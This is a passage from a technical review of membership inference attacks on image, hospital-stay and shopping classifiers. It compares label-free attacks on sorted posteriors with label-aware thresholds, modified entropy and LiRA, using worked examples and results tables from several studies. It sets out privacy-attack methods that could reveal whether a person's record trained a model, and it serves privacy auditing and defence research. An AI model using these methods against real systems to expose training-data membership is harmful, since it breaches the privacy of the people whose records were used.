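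The method assumes that the target's outputs on random inputs resemble its outputs on real non-members. If they did, a threshold that 10% of random inputs exceed would give a false-positive rate of about 10%. Jebreel and colleagues estimate that the actual rate was about 82% on the 100-class Purchase task and 99% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was about 10%, but the attack found only about 15% of members. They conclude that the attack needs few resources but its inferences are unreliable.

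*To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2021) gives a reason to doubt the assumption. Neural networks are often highly confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data, including images with scrambled pixels. The paper shows that, for a common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the largest posterior towards 1. A threshold set using random inputs therefore depends on how the attacker generates them. The threshold will be too high, causing the attack to miss members, if the target is very confident about the random inputs, and too low if the target is less confident about them than about real non-members.

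An attacker who can train a shadow model can use its outputs to set the threshold instead. Hintersdorf and colleagues did this for the largest posterior and for entropy, and compared both with the top-three attack. Their target models classified CIFAR-10 images. One was a simple network closely based on the design in *ML-Leaks*, and the others used the more modern ResNet-18 and EfficientNetB0. The table gives balanced accuracies calculated from their published rates.

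| Target | Test accuracy | Correctness baseline | Top three | Largest posterior | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple network | 59.0% | 0.705 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.4% | 0.653 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 71.1% | 0.640 | 0.646 | 0.648 | 0.648 |

The top-three attack never beat the threshold on the largest posterior. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the small differences may be noise, but they also found that giving the attack model more of the posterior vector didn't help significantly. The second and third probabilities therefore seem to add little. The label-free attacks clearly beat the correctness baseline only on ResNet-18.

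The attack on the simple network was also much weaker than the original CIFAR-10 attack, which had a recall of 0.82. It isn't clear why, since the networks were similar and had about the same test accuracy. False-positive rates were high, between 45% and 60% across the three targets. On a separate model that recognised dog breeds, the non-members wrongly classified as members had an average largest posterior of about 0.998. An attacker who sees only sorted posteriors has little information to distinguish such records from members.

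Hui and colleagues assume that the attacker has no label, but object to judging every record by one threshold. They also consider random images poor substitutes for non-members, so they alter real images instead, for instance with a filter that emphasises edges. Their attack, BlindMI, starts with a set of these artificial non-members and a set of records to test. It moves the output for one record at a time from the second set to the first. If the distance between the sets grows, the record is probably a non-member, because removing it leaves the second set with a higher share of members. BlindMI repeats this until the distance stops changing. Hui and colleagues report that it improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by nearly 20% over earlier attacks on some datasets. For attackers who know the true label, they suggest including p_y alongside the top three probabilities.

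## What the true label adds in theory

Suppose a target model with three classes returns the vector 0.90, 0.07, 0.03. An attack on sorted posteriors has to make the same guess whatever the record's true label is, but the loss depends on that label. If the true label is class 1, the prediction is right, p_y is 0.90 and the loss is 0.105. If the true label is class 2, the prediction is wrong, p_y is 0.07 and the loss is 2.66, which is unusually high for a record the model trained on.

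Entropy has the same weakness. Without the division by log n that Shokri and colleagues use, it is 0.386 whichever class is the true label. Song and Mittal point out that entropy is zero when a model gives probability 1 to the right class, and also when it gives probability 1 to a wrong one. They propose a modified entropy that depends on the true label y:

modified entropy = −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ p_i log(1 − p_i), where the sum covers every class except y

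The part with p_y falls to 0 as p_y approaches 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. The sum grows as the model gives more probability to wrong classes. In the example:

- If the label is class 1, the modified entropy is −0.10 log 0.90 − 0.07 log 0.93 − 0.03 log 0.97, or about 0.017.
- If the label is class 2, it is −0.93 log 0.07 − 0.90 log 0.10 − 0.03 log 0.97, or about 4.55.

| Measure | Label is class 1 | Label is class 2 |
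| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest posterior | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| Loss | 0.105 | 2.66 |
| Modified entropy | 0.017 | 4.55 |

### Why the best label-aware attack is never worse

An attacker who has the full posterior vector and the true label can run any attack on sorted posteriors by sorting the vector and ignoring the label. The best label-aware attack therefore does at least as well as the best label-free one, whether measured by balanced accuracy or by the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. This assumes that both attackers have the same shadow data and the same access to the target.

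The label helps in the following example. Suppose the target classifies all members correctly, with high confidence on 90% of them. It classifies 60% of non-members correctly, with high confidence on 70% of those. It misclassifies the other 40% of non-members, with high confidence on 30% of those.

| Target's output | Share of members | Share of non-members | Best guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
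| Correct, high confidence | 90% | 42% | Member |
| Correct, low confidence | 10% | 18% | Non-member |
| Wrong, high confidence | 0% | 12% | Non-member |
| Wrong, low confidence | 0% | 28% | Non-member |

An attacker who knows only the confidence cannot distinguish the first row from the third, or the second from the fourth. His best rule is to call every high-confidence record a member. This correctly identifies 90% of members but mislabels 42% + 12% = 54% of non-members, for a balanced accuracy of (0.90 + 0.46)/2 = 0.68.

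The correctness baseline identifies all members but misclassifies 60% of non-members as members, so it scores (1 + 0.40)/2 = 0.70. An attacker who has both pieces of information and follows the last column of the table identifies 90% of members and misclassifies only 42% of non-members, for a score of (0.90 + 0.58)/2 = 0.74.

The gap between 0.68 and 0.74 comes entirely from the confidently wrong outputs. These make up 12% of non-members, and non-members are half the test set, which gives 0.06. The label makes no difference for the low-confidence outputs, because "non-member" is the best guess whether the prediction is right or wrong. In general, the label improves balanced accuracy only if, for some sorted posteriors, the best guess depends on the label.

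The argument doesn't establish whether confidence or correctness gives the better attack, because an attacker can't determine either from the other. If the target were highly confident on only 50% of the non-members it classified correctly, the confidence attack would score 0.74 and the baseline would stay at 0.70.

### Why a trained attack can still be worse

The ordering applies to the best possible attacks, but an attacker has to learn an attack from a limited number of shadow-model outputs. If the classes behave alike, splitting those outputs to train a separate attack model for each class makes each model noisier with no benefit.

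The attack model can also fit the data badly. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) proposes that trained attacks are weak because they estimate the threshold unstably and receive probabilities instead of losses. Values of p_y of 0.999 and 0.9999 are nearly identical inputs to a neural network, but their losses, about 0.001 and 0.0001, differ tenfold. An overfitted target may give most of its members probabilities in this range.

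Sablayrolles and colleagues report that a threshold on the loss was 77.1% accurate against a small CIFAR-10 network, compared with 73.9% for the shadow-model attack. But they took the 73.9% figure from earlier work, and the precision and recall that Shokri and colleagues report for the same design and training-set size correspond to about 80% accuracy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is better.

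In a cleaner comparison, Song and Mittal took the best of six attack networks from earlier work by Jia and colleagues and tested it against class-specific thresholds on p_y. On a classifier of Texas hospital stays, the network was 74.0% accurate and the thresholds were 79.0% accurate. On a classifier trained on location data, the network was more accurate, at 81.1% to 76.3%. A label-aware network can evidently be less accurate than a rule that uses only part of its input, but it can also use information that the rule ignores.

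If an attack on sorted posteriors beats a trained label-aware attack, the attacker trained the label-aware model badly or on too little data. The result doesn't show that the label is uninformative.

### Finding p_y and judging each class separately

The label helps an attacker to find p_y in the vector, and it also lets him apply a different standard to each class.

When the target classifies a record correctly, p_y is the largest entry, so an attacker who always treats the largest entry as p_y picks the wrong entry only on records that the target misclassifies. If the target classifies all its members correctly, those records are all non-members, and knowing which entry is p_y can raise balanced accuracy by at most half the target's test error rate. In the worked example, the error rate is 40%, so the limit is 0.20, and the actual improvement was 0.06. For a target with 97% test accuracy,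 the limit is 0.015.

That limit doesn't apply to the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. If the target makes extremely confident but wrong predictions for 0.2% of non-members, an attacker without the label may have to raise the threshold above all of them to keep false positives at 0.1%, and so miss many members. An attacker with the label can rule these records out.

A separate threshold for each class can help even if every prediction is right. Suppose half the patients had short stays and half had long ones, and the attacker is choosing between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 on p_y.

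| Group | p_y at least 0.90 | p_y at least 0.98 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short stay, members | 95% | 70% |
| Short stay, non-members | 85% | 40% |
| Long stay, members | 60% | 20% |
| Long stay, non-members | 10% | 2% |

A single threshold of 0.90 gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65, and a single threshold of 0.98 gives 0.62. If the attacker uses 0.98 for short stays and 0.90 for long ones, balanced accuracy rises to 0.70.

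Some attacks have only one of these benefits. An attacker who sorts the vectors but still trains one attack model for each true label can set a different standard for each class, but he mostly loses track of p_y. For a record of class 2, the vectors (0.07, 0.90, 0.03) and (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) both become (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), although only the first is a correct prediction. The attack model for class 2 can still learn how often such confident outputs are wrong and give them less weight accordingly, but it can't identify which ones are wrong.

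Entropy with class-specific thresholds is an attack of this kind. On a Texas hospital classifier, Song and Mittal found that using a separate threshold for each class raised the entropy attack's accuracy from 58.3% to 60.2%, still below the 64.7% from a single threshold on p_y.

A correctness bit restores much of what sorting removes. With the bit, the attacker knows that p_y is 0.90 if the prediction is right and either 0.07 or 0.03 if it is wrong. With two classes, the bit always identifies p_y. The bit is also enough if the target classifies all members correctly, because a wrong prediction then proves that the record is a non-member, whatever the value of p_y.

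*ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021), a software tool for testing models against several types of privacy attack, includes an attack of this kind. Its black-box membership attack feeds the sorted posteriors into one small neural network and the correctness bit into another, then combines the results in a third. All 20 target models trained for the paper had 100% training accuracy, so the bit gave the attack everything that finding p_y could add. The attack model doesn't receive the class itself, so it can't set a different standard for each class.

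Liu and colleagues credit this attack to *ML-Leaks*, but the top-three attack in *ML-Leaks* has no correctness bit. The bit makes the attack label-aware, so an owner who runs a tool that cites *ML-Leaks* should check what the attack model receives.

| Input to the attack | Can the attacker find p_y? | Can the standard differ by class? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorted posteriors | No | No |
| Sorted posteriors, one attack model per true label | No, but he can learn each class's error rate | Yes |
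| Sorted posteriors and correctness bit | If the prediction is right, or there are only two classes | No |
| p_y with a single threshold | Yes | No |
| Full vector and true label | Yes | Yes |

### When the loss is all an attacker needs

Sablayrolles and colleagues derived the best possible attack for an attacker who knows even the target's weights. They make two main assumptions. One is that each record enters the training set independently, with probability λ. The other is about the randomness of training, which can produce different weights from the same data. They assume that the probability of ending up with particular weights is proportional to

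exp(−(total loss on the training records)/T)

Weights that fit the training data well are therefore more likely. The temperature T controls how random training is. As T approaches zero, training almost always finds the weights with the lowest loss.

The derivation compares two training sets that differ only in whether they contain the record z:

1. Adding z to the training set multiplies the relative probability of each possible set of weights by exp(−ℓ/T), where ℓ is the loss those weights give on z. Weights that fit z well become more likely.
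2. The probabilities must still add up to 1. The attacker therefore divides by the average of exp(−ℓ/T) over models trained on the other records without z.
3. This average defines a threshold for the record, τ(z) = −T log(average of exp(−ℓ/T)). It is roughly the loss that a model would typically have on z without training on it.
4. The weights of the target are then exp((τ(z) − ℓ)/T) times as likely if z is a member as if it isn't.
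5. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with λ to give the probability of membership. The attacker averages the result over what he doesn't know about the rest of the training set.

With T = 1, exp(−ℓ) is p_y, so the ratio is the target's p_y divided by the average p_y of models trained without the record. The following examples reuse the vector 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 and assume that half the candidate records are members. If the label is class 1 and models trained without the record give it an average p_y of 0.60, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability of membership is 0.60. If the label is class 2 and that average is 0.30, the ratio is 0.23 and the probability is 0.19.

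Given the attacker's assumptions about the other records, the target's weights affect the answer only through the loss on z. Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can inspect the weights has no advantage over one who knows the loss. An attacker who has only sorted posteriors lacks the loss he needs whenever the target's prediction is wrong, and he doesn't know when it is wrong.

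Using the same threshold on p_y for every record would be optimal only if τ(z) were the same for all of them. The result doesn't establish this, and Sablayrolles and colleagues treat it as a further approximation. Later attacks instead calibrate the threshold to each record.

The exact rule is also impossible to compute in practice, because the attacker would have to average over every possible training set. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) restates the rule and approximates it by averaging p_y over a set of shadow models.

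### Where the assumptions fail

In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) object to the assumption about training. Developers usually train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of records. The formula with T describes a method that adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Ordinary training takes a limited number of steps, often large, and its noise comes from the choice of records in each batch.

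Suri and colleagues derive the optimal attack on models trained with stochastic gradient descent and find that it does depend on the weights. Their formula includes the loss on the record, the gradient of that loss, and the curvature of the total loss around the point where training settles. An attacker with access to the weights could therefore do better than one who knows only the loss.

Their derivation assumes that the total loss is roughly bowl-shaped near its minimum, that training has settled down, and that removing one record leaves the curvature and the minimum loss almost unchanged. They expect the last assumption to hold for large training sets unless the record is an outlier, but outliers may be the records that most need protection.

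This objection weakens the claim that the loss is enough, but not the case for using the true label, because the gradient of the loss also depends on the label.

The assumption that records enter the training set independently can fail too. If a hospital's training data contains either all or none of a patient's visits, the losses on the patient's other visits are evidence about whether the visit being tested was in the training data.

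Lassila and colleagues study another kind of dependence, in graph neural networks, which classify each record partly from the records linked to it. Adding a record to the training set changes the model's outputs for its neighbours, so the optimal attack uses the neighbours' losses as well as the record's own. To compute those losses, the attacker also needs the neighbours' true labels.

### Whether the rest of the vector helps

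The assumption about training also implies that adding a record raises or lowers each model's probability by an amount that depends only on the model's loss on that record. For a given set of other training records, models with the same p_y should therefore distribute the remaining probability in the same way whether or not they trained on the record. Once the attacker knows p_y, he would learn nothing more about membership from the rest of the vector.

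Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*. They compare an attacker who receives the full vector with one who receives only p_y. Both attackers know the true label, and Zhu and colleagues move its entry to the front of the full vector. They assume that the vectors follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for random probabilities that add up to 1, with different parameters for members and non-members.

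They then derive upper limits on the two attackers' advantage, measured on the same scale that Yeom and colleagues use. The limit is higher for the attacker with the full vector, and the difference grows with the number of classes.

The result depends on the choice of parameters, which keeps the overall spread of the distribution the same for members and non-members. Under this constraint, when the model gives members a higher p_y on average, it also has to divide the remaining probability more unevenly among the other classes. The rest of the vector therefore contains information about membership.

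Upper limits are also a loose guide to what attackers can achieve. Zhu and colleagues' limit for the full vector keeps rising with the number of classes, even though the advantage can never exceed 1 on their scale. The gap between the limits can therefore widen without the attacks growing further apart.

Song and Mittal's attacks provide a rough check, because their modified-entropy attack uses the whole vector and their other main attack uses only p_y. The two were within half a percentage point of each other on most of the undefended classifiers. The exception was the location classifier, where modified entropy reached 78.1% and p_y reached 76.3%. The rest of the vector therefore seems to add little in most cases, at least when the attacker combines it with p_y in this way.

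### What a label-dependent threshold leaves uncertain

*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, by Ye and colleagues, treats an attack as a statistical test. The attacker initially assumes that the record is a non-member and rejects that hypothesis if the record's loss is below a threshold. The attacker sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of non-members, say 5%, would have losses below it.

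The threshold depends on which non-members the attacker uses for comparison. In Ye and colleagues' version of the original shadow-model attack, he collects the shadow models' losses on non-members with the same true label as the record. For a patient with a long stay, he uses non-members who also had long stays. If 5% of them have a loss below 0.105, he sets the threshold for that class at 0.105 and declares a long-stay patient a member if p_y is above 0.90.

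This removes the uncertainty about the label, but two other kinds remain:

- **The record's features.** Some long-stay patients are harder to predict than others. If training on an unusual patient raises p_y from 0.05 to 0.40, the model has revealed a lot about that patient, but the attack misses it because 0.40 is below the threshold. A typical patient might have a p_y of 0.95 without being in the training data, and the attack would wrongly declare that patient a member.
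- **The target model.** The threshold comes from shadow models trained on other data. If the target happens to be more confident than they are, even on non-members, more than 5% of non-members will pass.

A single threshold for all classes also leaves the label uncertain. Ye and colleagues make the same assumption about training as Sablayrolles and colleagues, and show that such a threshold approximates the most powerful test for a random record and a random model. Their derivation drops the average from step 2 above, the term that makes τ(z) differ between records. They say the result is "not an optimality guarantee" and offer it as an explanation of why thresholds on the loss work well in principle.

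The remaining uncertainty can be large. Ye and colleagues tested the label-dependent threshold on a shopping classifier trained on 10,000 records, using 999 shadow models. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, it found 6.6% of members, hardly better than guessing. They also tested an idealised attacker who knows every other record in the training set and can train models on exactly those records. This attacker found 81.6% of members at about the same false-positive rate.

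## Experiments that run both designs on the same models

In theory, the best label-aware attack is never worse than the best label-free one, but experiments are needed to measure how much the label helps in practice and whether a trained attack benefits from it. Scores from separate papers aren't comparable because the target models differ, so several groups have run both kinds of attack against the same undefended targets.

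### Four attacks on the same classifiers

Li and colleagues attacked five image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and five trained on CIFAR-100. They also attacked one classifier each for the Texas hospital stays, the 100-class shopping data and the MNIST digits. Each target had 10,000 training records, except the shopping classifier, which had 20,000.

For each dataset, they set aside 5,000 evaluation records. They trained the target on a random half of these and on records from a separate pool. They trained 50 shadow models, each on its own random half of the evaluation records and on records from a third pool. About 25 shadow models had therefore trained on any given evaluation record. Training shadow models on the evaluation records favors all the shadow-model attacks, and it is unrealistic for the one on sorted posteriors, because an attacker who doesn't know a record's true label can't train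 a shadow model on it.

The table gives the advantage of each attack. The CIFAR figures are averages over the five networks.

| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correctness baseline | Top three, sorted | Full vector, one attack model per class | Single threshold on p_y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 77.6% | 0.112 | 0.131 | 0.138 | 0.147 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.4% | 36.6% | 0.308 | 0.251 | 0.299 | 0.332 |
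| Texas | 81.5% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.161 | 0.191 |
| Purchase | 98.1% | 79.1% | 0.101 | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.145 |

On MNIST, where the generalization gap was under 2 percentage points, no attack had an advantage above 0.020.

The threshold on p_y beat the other three attacks on every dataset. The sorted attack came fairly close on CIFAR-10 and Purchase, but on Texas its advantage was only a little over half that of the threshold attack.

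On CIFAR-100 and Texas, the sorted attack did worse than the correctness baseline, which only checks whether the classifier's prediction matches the true label. An owner who tested the Texas classifier with the sorted attack alone would measure a balanced accuracy of 0.608, but anyone who knew the true labels could reach 0.643 with the baseline.

On Purchase, however, the sorted attack beat the original per-class design, 0.125 to 0.106. The per-class attack has more information, so its low score must come from the way its networks learned. A threshold on p_y, a single number from the same vector, reached 0.145. The per-class design divides its rows among 100 attack models, which may have lowered its score, but a shortage of data isn't an obvious explanation. With 50 shadow models of 20,000 members each, every class would have about 10,000 member rows on average if the researchers used them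 all, although many of those rows come from the same records and so are less useful than independent ones.

The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. Li and colleagues also tested a threshold on the loss, which is the same rule as a threshold on p_y except that the cut-off is chosen differently. On CIFAR-10, this changed the advantage from 0.147 to 0.156, more than the 0.007 difference between the per-class attack and the sorted one. The averages also combine networks with very different results. On CIFAR-100, the advantage of the best attack ranged from 0.256 for DenseNet to 0.411 for VGG-16.

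Long and colleagues' per-record attack, which also needs the true label, had an advantage of 0.211 on CIFAR-100, well below the sorted attack. In Li and colleagues' results, it did slightly better than the per-class attack on Texas, with an advantage of 0.167, and clearly better on Purchase, with 0.133, although they write that it does worse throughout.

### Which mistakes the label corrects

Li and colleagues explain why the label helps by comparing the threshold on p_y with a threshold on the largest posterior. They report that the difference between the two is highly correlated with the target's training accuracy. They argue that when training accuracy is low, the largest posterior for many members belongs to a wrong class, so it is a poor indicator of p_y. They report that the top-three attack performs much like the largest-posterior attack.

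Training accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The largest posterior fell furthest behind p_y on CIFAR-100, where the targets classified 98.4% of members correctly. Averaged by dataset, the difference follows the test error instead:

| Dataset | Test error | Advantage from p_y minus advantage from largest posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.9% | 0.002 |
| Purchase | 20.9% | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.4% | 0.034 |
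| Texas | 46.5% | 0.066 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.4% | 0.101 |

A likely reason is that the label mainly helps identify non-members that the target confidently misclassifies. Misclassified members are hard to find even with the label, because their p_y is always below 0.5 and a threshold will often reject them. This explanation is an inference from five datasets. A badly placed threshold may also account for part of the difference, because the attack on the largest posterior, as Li and colleagues describe it, sets its threshold using random inputs rather than shadow models.

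Song and Mittal provide a cleaner test. They attacked five undefended classifiers with thresholds on entropy and on p_y, using a shadow model to set both kinds of threshold in the same way. An attacker can calculate entropy from sorted posteriors, but the entropy attack here also uses the true label, because it has a separate threshold for each class. It would probably do somewhat worse without these per-class thresholds. The table gives the attacks' balanced accuracy.

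| Target | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correctness baseline | Entropy | p_y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100% | 83.0% | 58.5% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| Purchase | 99.8% | 80.9% | 59.5% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| Texas, less closely fitted | 81.0% | 52.3% | 64.4% | 60.2% | 67.8% |
| Texas, more closely fitted | 99.95% | 51.8% | 74.2% | 66.6% | 79.0% |
| Locations | 100% | 60.7% | 68.7% | 61.6% | 76.3% |

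The p_y attack outperformed the entropy attack by at most 1.4 percentage points on the two targets with test accuracy above 80%, and by 7.6 to 14.7 points on the three that misclassified many new records. On those three, the entropy attack also did worse than the correctness baseline, as the sorted attack did in Li and colleagues' experiments on Texas and CIFAR-100.

The two Texas classifiers had almost the same test accuracy and hidden layers of the same sizes, but one fitted its training data much more closely. The lead for p_y was 12.4 points on that classifier and 7.6 points on the other, which had 81.0% training accuracy. This is the opposite of what we would expect if low training accuracy made the label valuable, but it makes sense if the label works mainly by exposing misclassified non-members. A misclassified record is almost certainly a non-member if the target gets nearly every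 member right, but much less certainly so if the target gets 19% of members wrong.

### Sorting when the attacker has no label

*MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared nine attacks on six image datasets and four network designs. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four sets of scene photographs with 20, 40, 60 and 80 classes. The researchers split each dataset's 60,000 images into six equal parts. They used one part to train the target model and another as its non-members, two more in the same way for a single shadow model, and the last two to test defences.

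They averaged each attack's accuracy over the four network designs. On CIFAR-100, they report these scores:

| Name in the paper | What the attack uses | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NN-sorted | All posteriors, sorted | 0.975 |
| NN-top3 | The three largest posteriors, sorted | 0.974 |
| NN-normal | All posteriors, in class order | 0.953 |
| Metric-corr | Whether the prediction is correct | 0.838 |

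The first three attacks don't use the true label and share the same kind of attack model, so comparing them isolates the effect of sorting. Sorting cut the share of wrong guesses from 4.7% to 2.5%, and then keeping only three of the 100 sorted posteriors made almost no difference.

Sorting can't have added information, so it presumably made the pattern easier to learn. An attack model given posteriors in class order has to find the largest of 100 numbers wherever it occurs, while sorting always puts it first. Sorting also helped Chen and colleagues' label-free attack on deleted records.

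He and colleagues credit NN-normal to Shokri and colleagues, but unlike the original design, it uses one attack model for all classes and never receives the true label. NN-sorted's better results than NN-normal are therefore not evidence that sorted posteriors beat the original design.

The NN-normal+label attack did best overall. He and colleagues credit it to Nasr and colleagues, who gave their network the true label as a one-hot code. In He and colleagues' version, the "label" is only a bit that records whether the target's prediction was correct. This bit was nearly as useful as the true label in this experiment because the targets had a training accuracy of 100%. A wrong prediction therefore meant the record was a non-member, and after a correct one the attack model could read the true label off the unsorted vector. On a target that misclassifies many of its members, such as the Texas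 classifier with 81.5% training accuracy, the bit would not give the attack model the true label for those records.

On CIFAR-100, using the true label barely improved accuracy. When He and colleagues chose the strongest of the nine attacks for each target, the average accuracy was 0.976, only 0.001 higher than the sorted attack's. On the 40-scene dataset, the attack with the correctness bit reached 0.968, compared with 0.965 for p_y and 0.958 for entropy, both with class-specific thresholds.

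### Why confidence was enough in one study and not in the other

The top-three attack on CIFAR-100 had a balanced accuracy of 0.751 for Li and colleagues and 0.974 for He and colleagues. The generalization gap doesn't explain the difference, since it was 62 percentage points in the earlier study and 67.5 in the later one. In both studies, the targets misclassified nearly two-thirds of new images, so there should have been many mistakes that the true label could correct.

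The difference seems to come from how closely the targets fitted their members. He and colleagues trained every target for 100 passes without randomly altering the images, and the targets classified every member correctly on all six datasets. Once a target does this, further training can't improve its training accuracy, but it can keep pushing each member's p_y towards 1. If non-members get less confident predictions, whether right or wrong, an attacker can separate the two groups using the largest posterior alone, without the true label.

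He and colleagues observed something like this when they attacked a MobileNetV2 network at different stages of training on CIFAR-10. After 20 passes, the gap between the network's accuracy on members and on new images was 0.202, and the attack with the correctness bit was 58.3% accurate, slightly worse than the 60.1% that the correctness baseline would give. From about 40 passes the gap held steady at around 0.3, which puts the baseline at 65%, but the attack kept improving and reached 78.3% after 60 passes. They report these results only for the label-aware attack, so applying them to the difference between the two studies' sorted attacks is an inference.

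These results also break a pattern that Li and colleagues had noticed. In their experiments, the best attack's advantage was generally between g/2 and g, and except on MNIST it was always less than 1.5 times the baseline's. They left open whether there was a reason for the upper limit. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.825 for the attack with the correctness bit. That is an advantage of 0.325, which is larger than the gap of 0.307 and more than twice the baseline's advantage of 0.153. An owner therefore can't treat g as an upper limit on an attacker's advantage.

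He and colleagues propose a better predictor than the gap. They calculate the entropy of the target's output for every member and non-member, then measure how different the two sets of values are with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. On CIFAR-10, this distance had a correlation of 0.991 with the accuracy of the sorted attack, compared with 0.756 for the gap. Across all their datasets and networks, they fitted a straight line:

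accuracy of the sorted attack ≈ 0.716 × distance + 0.416

For a VGG11 network trained on CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.492, so the line predicts an attack accuracy of 0.768, and the actual accuracy was 0.760. The line can't hold for targets that leak very little, since at a distance of zero it predicts 0.416, which is worse than guessing. For the attack with the correctness bit, the best predictor was the same distance calculated from the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the true label. An owner has both members and labels, and can calculate either distance without training a shadow model.

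### Whether each class needs its own threshold

Song and Mittal tested class-specific thresholds on the less closely fitted of their two Texas classifiers. For each class, they chose the threshold that best separated the shadow model's members from its non-members. Compared with a single threshold for all classes, this raised attack accuracy from 64.7% to 67.8% for p_y and from 64.8% to 67.7% for modified entropy.

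The correctness baseline, which only checks whether the prediction is right, was 64.4% accurate on the same classifier. A single threshold on p_y added only 0.3 percentage points and class-specific thresholds added another 3.1, so nearly all the benefit of seeing p_y on this target came from setting a separate threshold for each class.

Li and colleagues, however, got 69.1% accuracy from a single threshold on p_y, which is better than Song and Mittal did with 100 thresholds. Their target was a similar Texas classifier, on which the baseline was 64.3% accurate. The targets weren't identical, and Li and colleagues had 50 shadow models trained on many of the evaluation records. Even so, the two versions of the single-threshold attack differed by more than four points, which suggests that part of the gain from class-specific thresholds may depend on how well the attacker sets the single threshold.

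Carlini and colleagues found no such gain when they adjusted the loss by a separate amount for each class. Their targets were much better classifiers, with a test accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100, and they used 256 shadow models. They also ran complete earlier attacks on the same targets, with these balanced accuracies:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 78.0% |
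| Original attack, using the vector and true label | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Modified entropy, judged class by class | 59.5% | 77.3% |

On CIFAR-10 the three attacks performed almost equally well, and on CIFAR-100 the simplest one performed best. All three use the true label, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse an attack would do without it.

Better generalization may not be the only reason for the conflicting results. Song and Mittal argue for class-specific thresholds because an unbalanced dataset can make a model more confident about some classes than others. The CIFAR datasets have the same number of images in every class, while hospital procedures vary in how common they are. But attack accuracy can differ between classes even when they are balanced. For a VGG11 network on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found an attack accuracy of 84.5% on one class, with a gap of 0.409, and 73.4% on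 another, with a gap of 0.169.

The evidence supports only the claim that class-specific thresholds can help on some targets, though the 2026 review by Jebreel and colleagues still lists them as an improvement on a single threshold. An attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so he can test both versions on shadow models he didn't use to set the thresholds and keep whichever works better.

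### Comparisons from 2025

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, tested how much the number of posteriors matters when the attacker still uses the true label. They ran the original per-class attack on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using the largest posterior, the largest three, or all ten. The versions with three and ten posteriors found largely the same members, while the version with one found a more distinct set. The researchers explain that posteriors beyond the third are usually close to zero. This suggests that when the top-three attack does worse than a label-aware one, the missing label matters more than the missing posteriors, at least with ten classes.

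They also repeated each attack six times with different random seeds and compared the members that it found at a false-positive rate of 10%. They measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of members found by both by the number found by either. If each run found 100 members and they had 57 in common, the overlap would be 57/143, or 0.40. The average overlap was below 0.4 for attacks with any randomness in their construction, and the original per-class attack was among the least consistent. A record that one run misses may therefore be found by the next. This doesn't undermine the average scores in the earlier studies, because two runs can find different members and still have the same accuracy.

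Many developers now take a network pre-trained on a large general dataset and adapt it to their own task. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on image networks adapted by replacing the final layer and training only the new one. It compared the top-three attack, which used one shadow model, with LiRA, which used 64, and with a single threshold on the loss, which needs the true label and some known non-members but no shadow model. The table gives the share of members each attack found on CIFAR-100 at a false-positive rate of 10%, where guessing would find 0.10.

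| Training images per class | Top three, sorted | Single threshold on the loss | LiRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The label-free top-three attack and the label-aware threshold performed almost equally well at every size, and similarly so on CIFAR-10 and a two-class set of tissue images. This may be because adapted networks misclassify fewer new images than networks trained from scratch on so little data, so knowing the true label helps the attack in fewer cases.

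LiRA also uses the true label, comparing the target's p_y for a record with the p_y of shadow models that did and didn't train on that record. Since the simple loss threshold gained nothing from the label, LiRA's lead must come mostly from comparing each record with its own baseline. Another attack in the study, which trains no shadow models, supports this. It learns from known non-members how confident the target tends to be about a given kind of image, and sets a threshold for each record accordingly. With 16 training images per class, it found 77% of members, compared with 53% for the top-three attack and 52% for the single threshold on the loss.

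## Attacks on commercial services and with mismatched shadow data

In most of the comparisons so far, the attacker knew how the target was built and had shadow data from the same source as the target's training data. A real attacker may have neither advantage. The papers that introduced the two designs therefore also tested them on models trained by commercial services, which hide their algorithms, and with shadow data that differed from the target's training data.

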